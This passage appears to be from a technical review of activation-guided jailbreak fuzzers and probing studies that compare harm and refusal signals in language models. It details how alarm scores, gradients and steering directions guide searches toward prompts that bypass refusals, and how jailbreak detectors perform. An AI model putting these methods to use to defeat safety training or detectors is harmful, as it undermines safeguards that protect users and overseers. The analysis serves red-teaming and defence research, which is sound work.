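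Lee and colleagues compress $\bar{d}$ with a logarithm and add the helper's score for how well the rewritten prompt preserves the original intent. The total is the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which of ten ways of rewriting a prompt lead to high rewards. They also have the target answer each rewritten prompt and judge the response with a keyword list and a language model, but they don't use these judgments in the reward.

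Lee and colleagues report typical position scores between 5 and 10, which are hard to reconcile with their published formula. The formula gives a prompt at the benign centre a score of log 2, or about 0.69. To score 5, a prompt would have to be about 147 times as far beyond the midpoint as the benign centre is. The code may scale the score differently.

The reward also seems to have added little on most targets. When the team replaced the agent with random choices, which ignore the reward, the success rate fell by three percentage points or less on three of the four targets and by 15 points on GPT-4o-mini. These results come from a single run on 100 requests, so the small differences could be noise.

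| | NeuronFuzz | LatentBreak | xJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Selected neurons across the layers | Hidden state at one layer | Embedding from the last layer |
| Whose activations | The model it searches on | The target's | A separate helper's |
| What it rewards | A lower alarm score | A shorter distance to harmless prompts | A position nearer benign prompts, with intent preserved |
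| What it changes | The template | Words in the request | The whole prompt |
| Responses during the search | Only for the final check | One per round | One per rewritten prompt |

### Harm, refusal and novelty

All three designs rely on the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but a tester wants to know whether the model will refuse. A model may recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a harmless one because it contains an alarming word.

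Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signals for harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, they compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the chat-format tokens that follow it. The two signals are easiest to distinguish when the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In these cases, hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the chat-format tokens grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the chat-format tokens after the instruction cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

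The team then tested whether the signals have different effects. It used the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts as a harm direction, and between refused and accepted prompts as a refusal direction. Adding either direction to the model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, so that recognising harm meant agreeing rather than refusing. Adding the harm direction changed the answers about harmless requests from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left them at no.

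This suggests that NeuronFuzz's score is closer to a harm signal than to a refusal signal. Its training labels describe the harmfulness of the payload, and the score leaves out the chat-format tokens where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. The match is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues read hidden states at single tokens, while NeuronFuzz pools neuron outputs over the whole prompt.

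The distinction could be a problem for a fuzzer that changes templates, because a score that tracks harm may barely improve when a template works only by suppressing refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made the model treat a harmful request as harmless, while templates and adversarial suffixes more often suppressed refusal and left the harm signal high. A detector built on that signal still flagged every successful template jailbreak on the two Llama models, but only 53.5% on Qwen2. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in late layers, and proposes an explanation similar to Zhao and colleagues' for some successful jailbreaks.

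A candidate's harm score can be useful even if it stays on the harmful side of a detector's threshold, because the fuzzer only needs to rank candidates, and the score may still be well below those of its rivals. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) notes that feedback in grey-box fuzzing only has to correlate with progress towards the desired outcome.

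Tracking refusal directly is harder to set up than tracking harmfulness, because the datasets already include harm labels, while the tester has to generate and judge responses to get refusal labels. A refusal probe also needs examples of the model complying with harmful requests. On GPT-OSS-20B, the 0.35% success rate reported earlier amounts to only 14 such examples among 4,000 prompts.

Refusal may also be harder to read from activations than harmfulness. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), early research found a single direction that controls refusal, but later work found many. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) looked for a single direction using 70 harmful prompts. It started the model's answers with a mildly agreeable phrase, which led the model to refuse 41 prompts and comply with 29. The best single direction ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one about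 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Combining about 30 directions raised this to roughly 84%, although that figure is probably too high because there were so few prompts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found harm easier to separate than refusal in most of its settings.

The score also depends on which layer the activations come from. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grew towards the final layers and pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. LatentBreak tends to use late layers, so if other models work the same way, its distance probably reflects refusal as well as harm, even though its centre comes only from harmless prompts.

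How closely harm and refusal are linked may depend on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal in one of them responds to broad moral content rather than specifically to harm. On GPT-OSS, harmful and harmless prompts were easy to separate, but the harm signal was nearly unrelated to the refusal signal, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The evidence that the two signals have separate effects is weaker. In that study, it depends on a Qwen model, because another result failed to reproduce when the researchers compared it with steering in random directions.

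Novelty, the signal closest to AFL's, rewards a candidate for producing activations that earlier tests did not produce. One way to measure it is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests has activated beyond a threshold. Novelty needs no labelled prompts, but it depends on the order of testing, so a prompt that is rewarded the first time can get no reward when it is tested again. It also doesn't guide the search toward prompts that the model will answer. A template in a rare language could activate many new neurons and still be no closer to getting an answer.

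## Probing studies: what activations show before any text is written

A fuzzer guided by the alarm score treats refused prompts with lower scores as closer to success. Researchers can test part of this assumption without running a fuzzer by recording a model's activations for thousands of prompts, letting the model respond, and checking whether the activations predict the responses.

Most of this evidence is observational. A signal can predict refusals without helping to cause them, and in that case a template could change the signal without preventing the refusal. The studies also differ in whether they train probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones or successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Choosing among ten refused candidates is much more like the second task, because all ten contain the same harmful request.

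### Scores of successes and failures

Xu and colleagues first tested their probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts without templates. They report an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, of between 0.969 and 0.999 on the five models. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so the probe had learned the task it was trained for.

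The more relevant test used the 4,000 harmful requests in templates whose success rates appeared earlier. The team put each request into one template, picked at random from 20 not used to train the probe, and compared the alarm score with the verdict on the model's response.

| Model | Successes out of 4,000 | Mean score without a template | Mean score of failures | Mean score of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
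| Gemma-3-4B | 1,550 | 0.976 | 0.913 | 0.572 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 894 | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.586 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 568 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.557 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.492 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.633 |

Templates lowered the average score even when they failed. Successful prompts scored much lower than failed ones on every model, by 0.33 to 0.48.

Averages can hide a lot of overlap between successes and failures. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, the failures averaged 0.937, but up to 14% of them could have scored at or below 0.557, the average for successes. That would be about 490 failed prompts, compared with only 568 successes in total.

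Xu and colleagues also tested whether success rises steadily as the score falls. They sorted the 4,000 prompts by score, divided them into ten groups and calculated the success rate in each. The rank correlation between the groups' scores and success rates was −0.976 for Gemma-3-4B, −0.964 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.927 for DeepSeek-R1-14B, where −1 means that the two orders are exactly reversed. With ten groups, −0.976 means that the order is exactly reversed except for two swapped pairs of neighbouring groups.

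These correlations compare groups of 400 prompts and ignore the size of the differences between them. Suppose the success rate rose by one point per group, from 10% in the highest-scoring group to 19% in the lowest. The correlation would be a perfect −1, but a successful prompt would score lower than a failed one only about 57% of the time. The gaps in the table mean the real score must do better than this, but the correlations don't show by how much.

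The design also mixes the effect of the template with the effect of the request, because each request appears only once. A low-scoring group's success rate may come from better templates or from milder requests that the model would answer more readily in any template. The high scores without templates don't rule out milder requests, because the sigmoid function flattens differences near 1. Two requests with weighted sums of 7 and 12 both score above 0.999, but if a template lowers each sum by 7, they score 0.5 and 0.993. A fuzzer working on one payload needs the score to rank templates around that payload. A test of this would put each request into several templates and rank the templates for that request.

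The evidence is weakest on the models where a fuzzer most needs it. Xu and colleagues left Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B out of the correlation analysis because they had only 48 and 14 successes, too few to spread over ten groups. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.33 on GPT-OSS-20B, since scores lie between 0 and 1 and the standard error of an average over 14 independent prompts is therefore at most about 0.13. But the 14 may not be independent, because each template appeared about 200 times and one unusual template could account for all of them. Judging errors could also account for them, since a false-positive rate of 0.35% would be enough to produce 14 apparent successes on a model that never complied.

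### Predicting harm and predicting success

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) report even higher accuracy on a similar task. They trained a separate probe for every layer of three models, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Qwen3Guard-4B, a smaller version of one of the guard models that confirm NeuronFuzz's successes. The data were 4,982 prompts that a model should refuse and 5,000 that it should answer.

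The team controlled for style more carefully than NeuronFuzz did in its training data. They used another language model to rewrite each kind of prompt in the style of the other, so that a probe couldn't rely on tone alone. They also kept clusters of similar prompts together when splitting the data, so that near-copies of training prompts wouldn't end up in the test set.

The best probe in the first half of each model's layers classified between 99.2% and 99.5% of the test prompts correctly. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are slightly optimistic because they picked the best layer using the same test prompts, but accuracy differed little between layers.

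The team labelled each prompt by its source dataset and did not check whether each model refused it, so the probes are less about refusal than the paper's title suggests. A probe can reach 99% accuracy by recognising the kind of request that models are supposed to refuse, which is close to the harm label behind NeuronFuzz's score.

Collu and colleagues also tested whether the probes could guide a search. They modified AutoDAN to rank prompts by the probe's estimate of refusal instead of the likelihood of an agreeable opening. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the search succeeded on 28 to 32 of 100 requests with a first-layer probe and 79 to 82 with a layer-10 probe, depending on the type of probe. Unmodified AutoDAN succeeded on 89, but each iteration took two and a half to four times as long as in the layer-10 versions.

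Probes with similar accuracy on test prompts can differ greatly in how well they guide the search. One possible reason is that activations in the first layer still mostly reflect individual words. The words of a harmful request are enough to classify it, but they stay the same when the search changes the template around them.

A successful search is weak evidence for its feedback signal, as a check on the two smaller models shows. The team reversed the ranking so that the search favoured prompts with a higher predicted chance of refusal. This should have made the search much less successful if the probes had been guiding it, but the reversed search succeeded on 90–99% of requests on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 92–96% for the same probes used normally. On Qwen3Guard-4B, the ranges were 89–92% reversed and 82–96% normal. Almost any rewording was enough on these models, whatever the probe's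 estimate. The paper gives no reversed result for the 27B model, the one on which the choice of probe mattered.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, which is the outcome a fuzzer searches for. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and included the original requests, for a total of 10,800 prompts. Five models responded, and the HarmBench classifier determined which responses counted as successful jailbreaks. The probes' input was the hidden state at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers.

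For the main test, the team balanced successes and failures and included every attack method in both the training and the test data. It then repeated the test, leaving out the more successful methods from training one at a time and testing the probe on the omitted method. The ranges in the table cover three types of probe, one linear and two nonlinear.

| Model | Accuracy on known attack methods | Mean accuracy on held-out methods |
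|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The first column is direct evidence that activations contain information about success before the model writes anything. Its values are well below 99% because the task is harder and perhaps also because responses to the same prompt vary. If a model complied with half the prompts 80% of the time and with the other half 20% of the time, even a probe that estimated these rates perfectly could predict single responses with at most 80% accuracy.

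Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the attack method or the request. On Ministral-8B, one role-play method succeeded more than 90% of the time, while several methods that encode the request almost never did, so a probe could predict many outcomes just by identifying the method. Each request appears in 36 versions, and because the team divided the prompts at random, most requests probably occur in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore also learn which requests the model answers easily.

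The second column fits this explanation, since a probe that had learned to identify methods would have little information for classifying a new one. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, but add that a universal feature might exist in a form too complex for their probes to find.

The drop in accuracy may matter less for a fuzzer than it appears to. The held-out tests seem to include all 300 prompts for a method, most of them failures. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most effective method succeeded only 14% of the time, so predicting failure every time would have been right at least 86% of the time on any method. The probes were right 55–64% of the time, so they predicted success far too often, as expected after training on balanced data. That is a problem for a detector with a fixed threshold, but ranking matters more for a fuzzer, and the study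 doesn't report how well the probes ranked prompts within a held-out method.

The problem is easier for NeuronFuzz. Its probe had not seen the 20 test templates, but it had seen others, and Kirch's methods cover a much wider range that includes encodings, misspellings and long lists of example conversations. A fuzzer that edits a few words at a time also stays close to its starting templates. The held-out results are more of a concern for a search that reaches formats unlike anything in the probe's training data.

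Kirch and colleagues also used each probe to push the model's hidden states towards "success" or "failure" while it processed 100 plain harmful requests. They kept only settings that left the model's general abilities nearly intact. The five models complied with an average of 21% of the requests without intervention. The most effective type of probe could raise this to 41% or lower it to 4.8%. The linear probe had weaker effects, raising it to 27.8% or lowering it to 15.2%. At least some of what the probes had learned therefore influences compliance. However, the team changed activations during the response as well as the prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate what happens during prefill.

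### Where successful jailbreaks move

If a successful template changes the model's activations, they could become similar to those for harmless prompts, or they could end up unlike those for either harmful or harmless prompts. Distance from the activations for harmless prompts is useful as a reward only if successful jailbreaks reduce it.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, supports the first possibility. The researchers trained probes on safe and harmful prompts at each layer of five models, then applied the probes to prompts from seven kinds of jailbreak. If a probe classified a jailbreak prompt as safe, they took this as a sign that the attack had disrupted the model's recognition of harm. They used linear, cluster-based and other probes so that the findings would not depend on one design. They report that jailbreaks generally move activations towards the safe region.

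The study then traces the effect to individual attention heads and feed-forward layers by measuring how strongly each one's output favours a word typical of refusal over a word typical of agreement. According to He and colleagues, jailbreaks strengthen the components that promote agreement and weaken those that promote refusal, and these changes correlate with the shift in the probe's output across attacks and models. But the study chooses the two words that best match the probe's own direction, so some correlation between the two measurements is to be expected.

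In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) support the second possibility. They collected 32,507 prompts in three categories (harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks from seven attack methods) and mapped the last token's hidden state at each layer of Vicuna-7B. The successful jailbreaks left the region of refused prompts but formed regions of their own, with little overlap. The shift began in the early layers and was largest in the early and middle ones. In the middle layers the jailbreaks moved closer to the harmless prompts, and in the deepest layers some of them moved back towards the refused ones.

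Gao and colleagues call the edge of the refused region a safety boundary. To look for it, they moved the activations of refused prompts in random directions. Small shifts had little effect, but beyond a certain distance the refusal rate fell sharply, and that distance was greater in deeper layers. This suggests that refusal depends on the activations staying within a region, not only on one particular direction. However, a large random shift can also garble a model's output, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean that the model is helping with more of the requests.

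A second experiment pushed extreme activation values back towards the average. This raised the share of jailbreak prompts that fell inside the region of harmful prompts from under 40% to 100%. On Vicuna-7B, the share of attacks that failed rose from 4% to 100% for GCG and from 30% to 76% for PAIR, but only from 6% to 44% for AutoDAN. If the AutoDAN prompts also ended up inside the region, more than half of them still worked, so being in that region can't be enough to produce a refusal.

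The same study appears to contradict the results of every linear probe discussed so far. Gao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless activations overlap, and that in most layers no straight boundary separates them. They attribute earlier findings of separation, including those in a paper by He's team, to small samples. When they repeated that paper's analysis with about 100 prompts of each type, the groups looked separate, but with 5,000 of each they overlapped.

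They are right to warn about small samples. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and with fewer prompts than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. Testing the classifier on new prompts guards against this, and Xu and colleagues and Collu and colleagues did so with 4,000 and about 1,500 prompts respectively. Gao's team saw overlap in maps that compress those thousands of dimensions into very few, but two groups that overlap on such a map can still be easy to separate along a direction it leaves out. Vicuna-7B, which had no dedicated safety training, may also represent harm less clearly than the models in the other studies, but the maps can't show whether it does.

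The work by Zhao and colleagues described earlier complicates both accounts, because the templates in their experiments mostly suppressed refusal and left the harm signal high. This is hard to reconcile with He's finding that jailbreak prompts move towards the safe region, unless the probes in *JailbreakScope* respond partly to refusal. They could, because safe and harmful prompts normally differ in both harmfulness and refusal, and a probe trained to tell them apart can use either difference.

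NeuronFuzz's averages fall in between. Successful prompts scored far below failed ones, which suggests that the harm signal does weaken. But on four of the five models, the average successful prompt still scored above 0.5, on the harmful side of the scale. The score seems to reflect how much a template has weakened the signal, even when the prompt still looks harmful.

The findings also conflict on whether jailbreaks share a common mechanism. He and colleagues report the same pattern across all seven attacks, while Kirch and colleagues found that what predicts success for some attacks often fails to predict it for others. Both could be right if many attacks weaken the harm signal to some degree, while other features, which differ between attacks, determine whether the model complies. A fuzzer guided only by the harm signal would then compare variants of one template more reliably than templates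 of different kinds.

The probes that read only the prompt produce their scores at prefill, so those scores can't reflect anything that happens after the first word of the response. He and colleagues, who followed the signals token by token through the response, point out that a model can begin with a refusal and still produce harmful content later.

### The score as a detector

The alarm score can also serve to catch jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues noticed that benign prompts score near 0 and plain harmful requests near 1, with successful jailbreaks often in between. They therefore built a detector that responds to the middle of the scale:

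$$D = 1 - |2S - 1|$$

where $S$ is the alarm score. $D$ is 1 when $S$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 at either end. The average successful jailbreak on DeepSeek-R1-14B has an alarm score of 0.557, which gives a $D$ of 0.89. The average failed attempt, at 0.937, gives 0.13.

The team tested how well the detector identified successful jailbreaks on three models, using the 4,000 requests in templates and the prompts without templates. The AUROC averaged 0.956, and the detector caught 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%.

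These results are better evidence about single prompts than the ten-group correlations are. Even if every false alarm was a failed jailbreak attempt, at least 57% of the attempts the detector flagged on DeepSeek-R1-14B succeeded, compared with 14% of all attempts. The corresponding figures are 69% and 22% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 81% and 39% on Gemma-3-4B. The score therefore distinguishes successes from failures much better than in the example with 57% correct rankings, although milder requests could explain part of the difference.

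The reported average precision of 0.88 (the share of alarms that are correct) doesn't fit the other figures. With 5% false alarms and the numbers of successes in the test, precision should be between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the model and on whether the test included the plain harmful requests. A different threshold can't explain the mismatch. The reported F1 score, which combines precision with the share of jailbreaks caught, implies that the detector caught about 90%. Catching more than the 87.9% caught at 5% false alarms requires a looser threshold, which produces at least as many false alarms and should have lowered precision. The figures would make sense if the team had calculated precision on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, with 10–14% false alarms.

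Precision measured on a test set has little bearing on ordinary use, because it depends strongly on the mix of inputs. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 inputs to a deployed model is a successful jailbreak. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are jailbreaks, and the detector catches 88 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Only 88 of the 5,083 alarms, or 1.7%, are correct, so a reviewer would have to check about 57 false alarms for each jailbreak the detector catches.

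A detector like this can still narrow a search. It flags about 5% of the inputs, and these contain 88% of the jailbreaks, so a slower and more accurate check could focus on them. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar role, describing the detector as a source of signals for later verification. Once a search has used a signal as its objective, however, that signal is no longer an independent check on what the search finds.

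The false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be well below 5%. Failed jailbreak attempts made up a large part of the test's negative cases and probably caused many of the false alarms, whereas most real users ask harmless questions, which score close to 0. However, the benign test prompts had no templates around them. A harmless request inside an elaborate role-play might score in the middle of the scale, and real users write many such prompts. If 1 input in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the same share of jailbreaks were caught, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct.

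## Controlled experiments: changing only the feedback signal

The alarm score can pick out likely jailbreaks among existing prompts, but a fuzzer has to produce new ones. To test whether the score helps with that, Xu and colleagues ran the same fuzzer, NeuronFuzz, with different kinds of feedback on GPT-OSS-20B, the model that complied least often in their earlier tests.

### Labels, scores and gradients

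Three versions of NeuronFuzz searched for templates that work on 100 payloads. All three used the same seed templates, the same model for proposing replacement words and the same number of candidates. One version generated responses and used yes-or-no success labels as feedback, and another used the alarm score. Both changed words at random positions. The full NeuronFuzz also used the alarm score, but picked positions with the score's gradient. The team ran 100 iterations instead of the usual 20 to give the weaker versions more time to succeed.

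| Discovery rate on GPT-OSS-20B | Random positions | Positions chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no response labels | 4% | Not tested |
| Alarm score | 21% | 99% |

With random positions, replacing the labels with the score raised the discovery rate by 17 points. That is nearly four standard errors for samples of 100, so it is probably not due to chance, although the paper gives only one result per version and no measure of variation between runs. Choosing positions by gradient added another 78 points. The full version hardly needed the extra time, since it reached 96% in 20 iterations in the team's main experiment.

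Ranking alone therefore accounts for the smaller step, but the two effects can't be fully separated because one cell in the table is empty. Xu and colleagues used random positions with the labels because a yes-or-no label has no gradient. A fuzzer could still take the gradient from the probe and use the labels only to decide which candidates to keep. If that version reached 90%, picking the right words would explain most of the gain, and ranking by score would add only nine points. If it reached 10%, the gradient would be of little use without the ranking. Both steps rely on activations, so the missing result doesn't affect the comparison between 4% and 99%.

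A rough calculation suggests why positions could matter so much. Suppose that a template has 300 words, that only ten of them strongly affect refusal, and that the fuzzer replaces two words at a time. If it chooses words at random, about 7% of mutations change at least one of the ten. The other 93% use up candidates on changes that have little or no effect, and ranking those candidates can't make them useful. A gradient that identifies the ten words avoids most of this waste.

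### How fair was the comparison?

In its main experiment, NeuronFuzz runs a separate search for each payload. If the label version did the same, its feedback was always zero until the first success, which is what the discovery rate counts, so the 4% is close to the result of a search with no feedback. Labels are more useful when several payloads share a search, because a template that works on one payload is a promising starting point for another.

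The timing of the successes fits this. When the label version succeeded, it needed an average of 18.3 responses out of a budget of at least 100. If every payload had the same small chance of success on each attempt, the successes would have been spread over the whole budget, with an average of at least 50 responses. Apparently, a few payloads were easy and the rest of the search added little.

The versions may also have differed in which templates they kept. Xu and colleagues write that the label version followed LLM-Fuzzer's ranking strategy. If it also discarded failed templates, as GPTFuzzer does, almost all its candidates were one mutation away from a seed. The score version keeps its candidates, so mutations can accumulate over many iterations. A heavily altered template might succeed more often even if the ranking were useless. The team could have tested this by running a version that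 kept every candidate and ranked them at random.

Other differences favoured the label version. It could check its candidates' responses throughout the search, whereas the score versions generated only one response per discovery, for the final check, so they could not detect a working template if the search settled on another. The experiment also gave every version the same number of candidates, even though response labels took more computing time per candidate.

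The result for response labels also depends heavily on the mutator. LLM-Fuzzer uses response labels too, but it has a language model rewrite whole templates. It reached 48% on the same target, more than twice the 21% for the alarm score with random word replacements. The 4% was measured with response labels and a weak mutator, so it shouldn't be treated as the normal performance of response-based fuzzing.

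GPT-OSS-20B is also the most favourable case for a continuous score. On Gemma-3-4B, which complied far more often, even an unguided search would soon find a jailbreak for most payloads. Xu and colleagues don't report the same comparison on a model that is easier to jailbreak.

Another of their experiments avoids a weakness of the earlier probing test, in which low-scoring prompts may have contained milder requests. The team searched for templates that work across many payloads, using the average alarm score over 100 payloads as feedback. As the average score fell, success rates rose on all five models, mostly in the early iterations. Milder requests can't explain this trend, because the search changed only the templates. But the experiment had no comparison run with different feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from accumulating changes to the templates.

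### Which neurons to read

Using Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues also varied how the score was built while leaving the rest of NeuronFuzz unchanged. One version chose neurons by a z-score, a simpler statistic that doesn't require repeatedly sampling the training data. Another left out the paired prompts with templates. The last used the same number of neurons, picked at random.

| Version of the score | AUROC on prompts without templates | Rank correlation with success | Discovery rate |
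|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.989 | −0.964 | 100% |
| Neurons chosen by z-score | 0.974 | −0.737 | 82% |
| No paired templates | 0.834 | −0.437 | 74% |
| Random neurons | 0.682 | 0.121 | 16% |

The random neurons separate harmful from harmless prompts better than guessing, so some information about harm is spread widely through the network. But their score doesn't rank jailbreak prompts in the right order, and the search using it did no better than the seed templates, for which the paper reports 25% before any mutation. The other versions did much better, so the fuzzer's success on this model depends on using informative neurons.

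The z-score version classifies harmful prompts almost as well as the full version, with an AUROC only 0.015 lower, yet it failed on 18 payloads on which the full version succeeded. It would have looked like a good replacement if judged only by its ability to recognise harmful prompts.

The results for the version without paired templates are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues conclude that neurons selected from plain prompts generalise poorly to prompts with templates, which would explain the weaker correlation and the lower discovery rate. But this doesn't explain the drop in AUROC, because the test prompts for that measure had no templates either, and a probe trained on the same kind of prompt should do well on them. The eight-point gap between this version and the z-score version is also small enough to be due to chance.

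The type of classifier also matters. Xu and colleagues chose Elastic Net based on a comparison of five classifiers that all used the same selected neurons but whose scores tracked success to very different degrees.

| Classifier | Average strength of rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with Elastic Net | 0.956 |
| Small neural network | 0.893 |
| Single linear layer | 0.642 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.586 |
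| Logistic regression with squared penalty only | 0.575 |

The methods in the first and last rows are both logistic regression and differ mainly in the penalty on the weights. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, their correlations were −0.927 and −0.438. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from how Elastic Net treats weak and overlapping neurons, but they don't test this.

The small neural network came close to Elastic Net on two models but fell behind on Gemma-3-4B, with −0.814 against Elastic Net's −0.976, so a more flexible classifier didn't reliably produce a better ranking. The team didn't run the fuzzer with the four alternatives, so their effect on the discovery rate is unknown. The team also didn't report AUROC for them, so we can't tell whether the probes that ranked poorly were also poor classifiers.

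### Why a good classifier can rank badly

AUROC measures how well a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas a fuzzer compares candidates that all contain the same harmful payload. A probe can therefore have a perfect AUROC and still rank the fuzzer's candidates in reverse order. In this invented example, both probes score every harmful prompt above the harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1.

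| Prompt | Chance that the model complies with the harmful request | Score from probe A | Score from probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmful request in template 1 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Harmful request in template 2 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful request in template 3 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

A fuzzer that looks for low scores would pick template 3 with probe A and template 1 with probe B. The training labels can't prevent this, because they mark all three harmful prompts as 1 and contain no information about how the model responds to them.

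Training can produce a probe that ranks poorly because several neurons may recognise harmful prompts equally well. Some may react only to dangerous words, which may also be the weakness of Collu and colleagues' first-layer probes. Others may be more closely tied to the processing that leads to a refusal. Both kinds are active on plain harmful requests, so a classifier can rely on either.

The search itself makes errors in the score more damaging, because the candidate with the lowest score may owe its place partly to a mistake by the probe. If the real differences between candidates and the probe's errors are independent and roughly follow bell curves, then

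$$\text{expected real advantage} = \text{apparent advantage} \times \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the real differences and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors. If the two spreads are equal, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. If the errors are three times as spread out, only a tenth is.

Rank correlations over groups of 400 prompts hide much of this, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out in a group average. They don't cancel out when a fuzzer chooses a single candidate, so the best evidence that the full alarm score remains useful despite these errors is the search result itself. On GPT-OSS-20B, the candidate the search settled on almost always worked, even though the search had spent 100 iterations pushing the score down. All of this evidence comes from the team that built NeuronFuzz.

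### Neuron coverage and its history

A fuzzer can also reward novelty instead of a lower alarm score. For a set of tests $X$, a network with $m$ neurons and an activation threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\text{coverage}(X) = \frac{\text{number of neurons } j \text{ with } \max_{x \in X} a_j(x) > t}{m}$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on test $x$. In the following invented example, a network has five neurons and a tester runs three tests in order.

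| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Neuron 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Coverage so far, threshold 0.25 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Coverage so far, threshold 0.50 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Coverage so far, threshold 0.75 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.50, a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep test 2, which activates neuron 2 for the first time, and discard test 3. With a threshold of 0.75, it would do the opposite. With 0.25, it would keep both, but coverage would then be complete and no later test could earn a reward.

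*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing image classifiers and other networks. It ran similar networks on the same inputs and looked for disagreements, using neuron coverage to measure how much of each network the tests had exercised. Later researchers tried to make the measure finer. DeepGauge divided each neuron's range into sections and counted how many the tests had reached. It also counted neurons whose activations went beyond the range seen in the training data. TensorFuzz grouped inputs with similar activations and treated each new group as new coverage.

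Critics found that some of these coverage measures were barely related to the quality of the model under test. Most of the early work was on image classifiers, so it was unclear how well coverage would work on language models. Saturation is also a problem. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 ordinary texts brought coverage of BERT, a small language model, to 100% at the lowest threshold and 99.9% at the middle one.

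### Coverage as a guide to jailbreaks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured how much coverage different kinds of prompt add. They added 500 prompts of one kind to a set of 1,500 everyday questions. On average across four models, paraphrases of the questions raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.2% of its starting value, plain harmful requests by 6.2% and jailbreak prompts by 15.2%. In the feed-forward layers, which NeuronFuzz reads, jailbreak prompts raised coverage by only 3.0%.

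Jailbreak prompts also added the most coverage on OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, the two of the four models without safety training, so getting past that training can't explain the increase on those two. On Pythia-12B, coverage rose 24.1% with jailbreak prompts, compared with 7.5% with plain harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may explain the result for these models. If so, coverage may rise mostly because jailbreak prompts look unlike everyday questions. Harmless requests in the same templates would have been a better comparison.

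The study also measured coverage over the first tokens of the response. On the three larger models, the difference in coverage between jailbreak prompts and paraphrases shrank as the model wrote more, and the team concluded that it was best to measure at the last token of the prompt. A tester would therefore gain little by waiting for the response before measuring either coverage or the alarm score.

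Zhou and colleagues then used coverage to guide a small search, which they describe as preliminary, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started with five jailbreak prompts and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. The guided search used the rewritten prompt that added the most coverage as the next seed, while the comparison search chose the next seed at random. Each search produced 50 prompts per round, for a total of 250.

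| Successful prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
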